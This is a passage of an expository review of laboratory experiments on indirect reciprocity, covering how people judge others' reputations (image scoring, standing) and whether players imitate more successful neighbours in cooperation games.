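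Over 16 rounds, players who had refused the seventh player were refused almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. They also made up for refusing the seventh player by refusing other people less, which would be pointless if they expected to be excused. Telling players explicitly about their recipients' own recipients made no obvious difference.

Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005), in *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation*, also gave donors this information. According to a recalculation by Gaudeul and colleagues, when the cost of helping was three fifths of the benefit, donors helped 26% of recipients who had refused a helper and only slightly more, 31%, of those who had refused a refuser. When the cost was one fifth of the benefit, the figures were 50% and 71%, but these come from only 17 decisions in total.

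Gaudeul and colleagues' own players made little use of the information on average. At the lower cost, they helped 47% of recipients who had refused a helper and 49% of those who had refused a refuser. The table of strategies shows that some players excused people who had refused a refuser and about as many condemned only those people, so the two groups cancelled out in the average.

Most players in both groups seem to have meant their answers, although the equal numbers might suggest that they had slipped. Gaudeul and colleagues estimated the slip rate at 7.5% by comparing what players said they would do with what they had just done. At that rate, slips by cooperators and simple discriminators would put three or four players in each group. In the cheaper game there were 11 and 13, and 15 of the 20 players who gave one of these answers in round 5 gave the same answer in round 11.

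Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation-based cooperation*, studied whether people seek out the information. They had 160 people play 100 rounds in groups of ten. Donors saw the recipient's last three decisions. In 12 of the 16 groups, they could also click on one of these decisions to see what the recipient had known at the time about the person he helped or refused. A click was free in half of these groups and cost 5 points in the other half, compared with 200 points for helping.

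Donors clicked for more information in about a third of the decisions where they could. Refusals drew 62.5% of the clicks when clicking was free and 87.5% when it cost something. Donors clicked most often when the recipient had a mixed record. They often helped recipients who had refused a defector, but much less often helped those who had refused a helpful person.

Swakman and colleagues then looked at players individually and could classify 131 of them. The largest group judged recipients only by their record, helping 4% of those who had refused three times and 81% of those who had helped three times. A substantial minority asked for the further information and acted on it. All but one of these players responded to the reasons for refusals, as simple standing requires. Only one responded to whether help had gone to a deserving person, which matters under stern judging. Players who always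 or never helped were relatively rare.

People use different rules to judge others. Many look only at what the recipient did, some excuse justified refusals, and hardly anyone condemns helping the undeserving.

### Why do so many people judge on actions alone?

In theory, discriminators who judge others only by their last action can't keep cooperation going for long once players make mistakes. Yet such discriminators are common in laboratory experiments, and there are several explanations for this.

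Milinski's explanation is that standing requires too much knowledge. To decide whether a refusal was justified, an observer must know whether the person refused help was in bad standing, which may depend on whether an earlier refusal was justified, and so on. One missing fact can make the judgement impossible, whereas a score that adds up many acts remains useful even if a few are missing. However, Milinski's players had watched every earlier interaction in their group, so missing information can't explain their behaviour. They may still have found it hard to remember and combine what they had seen. Swakman and colleagues' players could learn the background to a refusal with a click, and more of them used it. They clicked less often when it cost 5 points, although that was only 2.5% of the cost of helping.

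Berger and Grüne (2014), in *Evolutionary Stability of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, presented tolerant discriminators, who look at more than one past action, as an answer to this mismatch between experiments and theory. Engelmann and Fischbacher's players saw five actions, and their results show how much difference this makes. The table gives the average profit per round they report for each record. Since a player is donor in half the rounds, the profit equals half of 15 times the chance of receiving help, minus half of 6 times the share of helpful decisions. The middle column gives the chance of receiving help calculated from this equation.

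| Helpful decisions out of the last five | Chance of receiving help | Average profit per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 30% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 43% | 1.39 |
| 4 | 64% | 2.42 |
| 5 | 66% | 1.92 |

A fourth helpful decision out of five raises the chance of receiving help by 22 percentage points, but a fifth adds only one or two. A generally helpful player can therefore occasionally refuse a bad recipient and still be almost as likely to receive help. He cannot do this if others see only his last action. Helping four times out of five was the most profitable record in every group, and the most common among players whose records others could see.

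This cannot be the whole explanation. Gaudeul and colleagues showed players only their partner's last action and the situation behind it, and more than a quarter still judged on the action alone. These players may have been following a habit that works better outside the laboratory, where people usually know more than one thing about each other.

Gaudeul and colleagues' own explanation is that different types support one another in a mixed population. They applied the replicator equation to all 16 strategies possible with these records and found only two stable outcomes besides a population of defectors. If the cost of helping is low enough, cooperators coexist with players who refuse only those who refused a helper. At higher costs, the four strategies at the top of the table of answers coexist. In that mixture, helping someone who has just refused brings the same payoff as refusing them,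 so players who judge on the last action alone do as well as the others.

If slips and misread records each happen 7.5% of the time, their formulas give the four-strategy mixture when the cost is between about 17% and 40% of the benefit. The cheaper game lies inside this range and the more expensive one right at its edge. In round 11, 81% of players in the cheaper game and 73% in the more expensive one chose one of the four strategies, while random choices would have produced 25%. This is only weak support for the model, because the four strategies are exactly the ones that help everyone who has just helped, and most people would do that without any theory. The model also predicts no defectors, and it wrongly predicts that players who refuse only those who refused a refuser become more common as helping gets more expensive.

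### Players who look only at themselves

The three-type model leaves out people who ignore the recipient's record and help just often enough to protect their own. In 2001, Leimar and Hammerstein predicted that such players would invade a population of image scorers. Engelmann and Fischbacher found that about 15% of their players behaved this way. These players never helped while their own record was hidden, helped when it was visible, and showed no clear preference for recipients with better records.

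Engelmann and Fischbacher grouped these players with others who ignored the recipient's record and helped at least twice as often when watched. This group earned, on average, 1.23 times their session's average. Players who rewarded good records but cared little about their own record earned 0.69 times the average. Engelmann and Fischbacher conclude that, if success decided which types spread, the strategic players would drive out the rest and eventually undermine cooperation. They suggest that reciprocal players might survive if donors could tell justified refusals from selfish ones.

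### Do people copy whoever does better?

The replicator equation follows from imitation if people copy better earners in proportion to the difference in payoff. Most tests of such copying use the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate, and each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Players usually sit on a virtual grid, play only with their neighbours, and can see what those neighbours did and earned.

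Arne Traulsen and four colleagues used such a grid in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010) to measure how people change strategy. They found that people change spontaneously, without copying a more successful neighbour, more often than many models assume. In some of the earlier models, frequent spontaneous changes help reciprocators survive.

Jelena Grujić and colleagues tested a cruder rule, always copying the most successful neighbour, in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (2010). When they simulated it on a grid of 13 by 13 players, cooperation either vanished or became almost universal, depending on the starting mix, and never settled at the level they observed among people. Yet more than 70% of people's choices matched those of their most successful neighbour. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (2012), by Grujić and several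 colleagues, explains why such figures are misleading. The most successful neighbour has nearly always defected, so anyone who defects, for whatever reason, seems to be copying that neighbour.

People may instead respond to what others do and ignore what others earn. In "moody conditional cooperation", a person is more likely to cooperate if more neighbours cooperated in the last round and if he did so himself. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) shows that if people update in this way, cooperation falls to a low level whatever the shape of the network. Cooperators can survive in clusters when people copy the successful, but clusters don't protect them under this rule.

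Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, tested whether earnings matter. They had 144 people play 50 rounds on grids of 16, and told 80 of them what their neighbours earned. Cooperation fell from about 50% to between 30% and 40% in both conditions, but people who could see earnings responded more strongly to them. A player can earn at most 24 points per round, and the fitted formula gives the following chances that he changes his action.

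| Neighbour's earnings compared with the player's | Earnings hidden | Earnings visible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points less | 24% | 18% |
| The same | 29% | 29% |
| 10 points more | 35% | 44% |

The chance of switching rises with the difference in earnings, as the models assume. But under the proportional rule nobody switches unless the other person earned more, and here people often switched even when the other person had not. Grujić and Lenaerts think that pairwise comparison, under which players sometimes copy a less successful person, comes closer to what they observed. They add that players may have reacted emotionally to earning less, without intending to copy anyone.

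Earlier experiments disagree. Grujić and Lenaerts cite a 2007 study by Kirchkamp and Nagel, who found no difference between players who saw each neighbour's earnings and those who saw only the averages for cooperators and defectors. In a market game that same year, Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler found that people do imitate, and more so when the difference in earnings is larger. They also found that it matters whether people learn about their direct competitors or about people in the same role elsewhere.

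None of these grid experiments shows people copying a reputation strategy, because players copied or changed actions, and a discriminator's strategy is a rule for choosing actions. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2024) notes that cultural imitation requires people to know which strategies others use and which of them pay better. When defectors are rare, an onlooker can hardly tell a discriminator from a cooperator. In Engelmann and Fischbacher's experiment, players saw records but not other people's earnings, so they could not have copied the most successful players.

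### From one session to the long run

Engelmann and Fischbacher's sessions lasted little more than an hour, whereas Nowak and Sigmund needed millions of simulated generations to follow the cycles of cooperation and defection. In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, the mix of strategies did not change significantly between rounds 5 and 11, and two thirds of the players gave exactly the same answers both times. People are therefore fairly consistent over six rounds, but the mix could still be drifting between cooperators and discriminators too slowly to detect in that time.

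We also can't predict the final state from who earns most in one session. Strategic players did well in Engelmann and Fischbacher's groups because about half the others rewarded good records. If strategic players replaced those donors, good records would be rewarded less often, and keeping one would eventually stop being beneficial. The replicator equation needs the payoffs at every mix of players along the way, but an experiment measures them only at the mix in its own groups.

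Players who know when a session will end may also behave differently near the end, an effect that doesn't arise in a game with a constant chance of another round. Engelmann and Fischbacher's players knew how long they would play, and help fell in the last two rounds, almost entirely because the strongly strategic players stopped helping even when their records were visible. Gaudeul and colleagues avoided this by not announcing the number of rounds.

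*The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory* (2023) urges care in comparing experiments with models of imitation. Many models assume that mutation is rare, whereas participants in a laboratory bring a mixture of strategies with them and keep trying different ones throughout the session.
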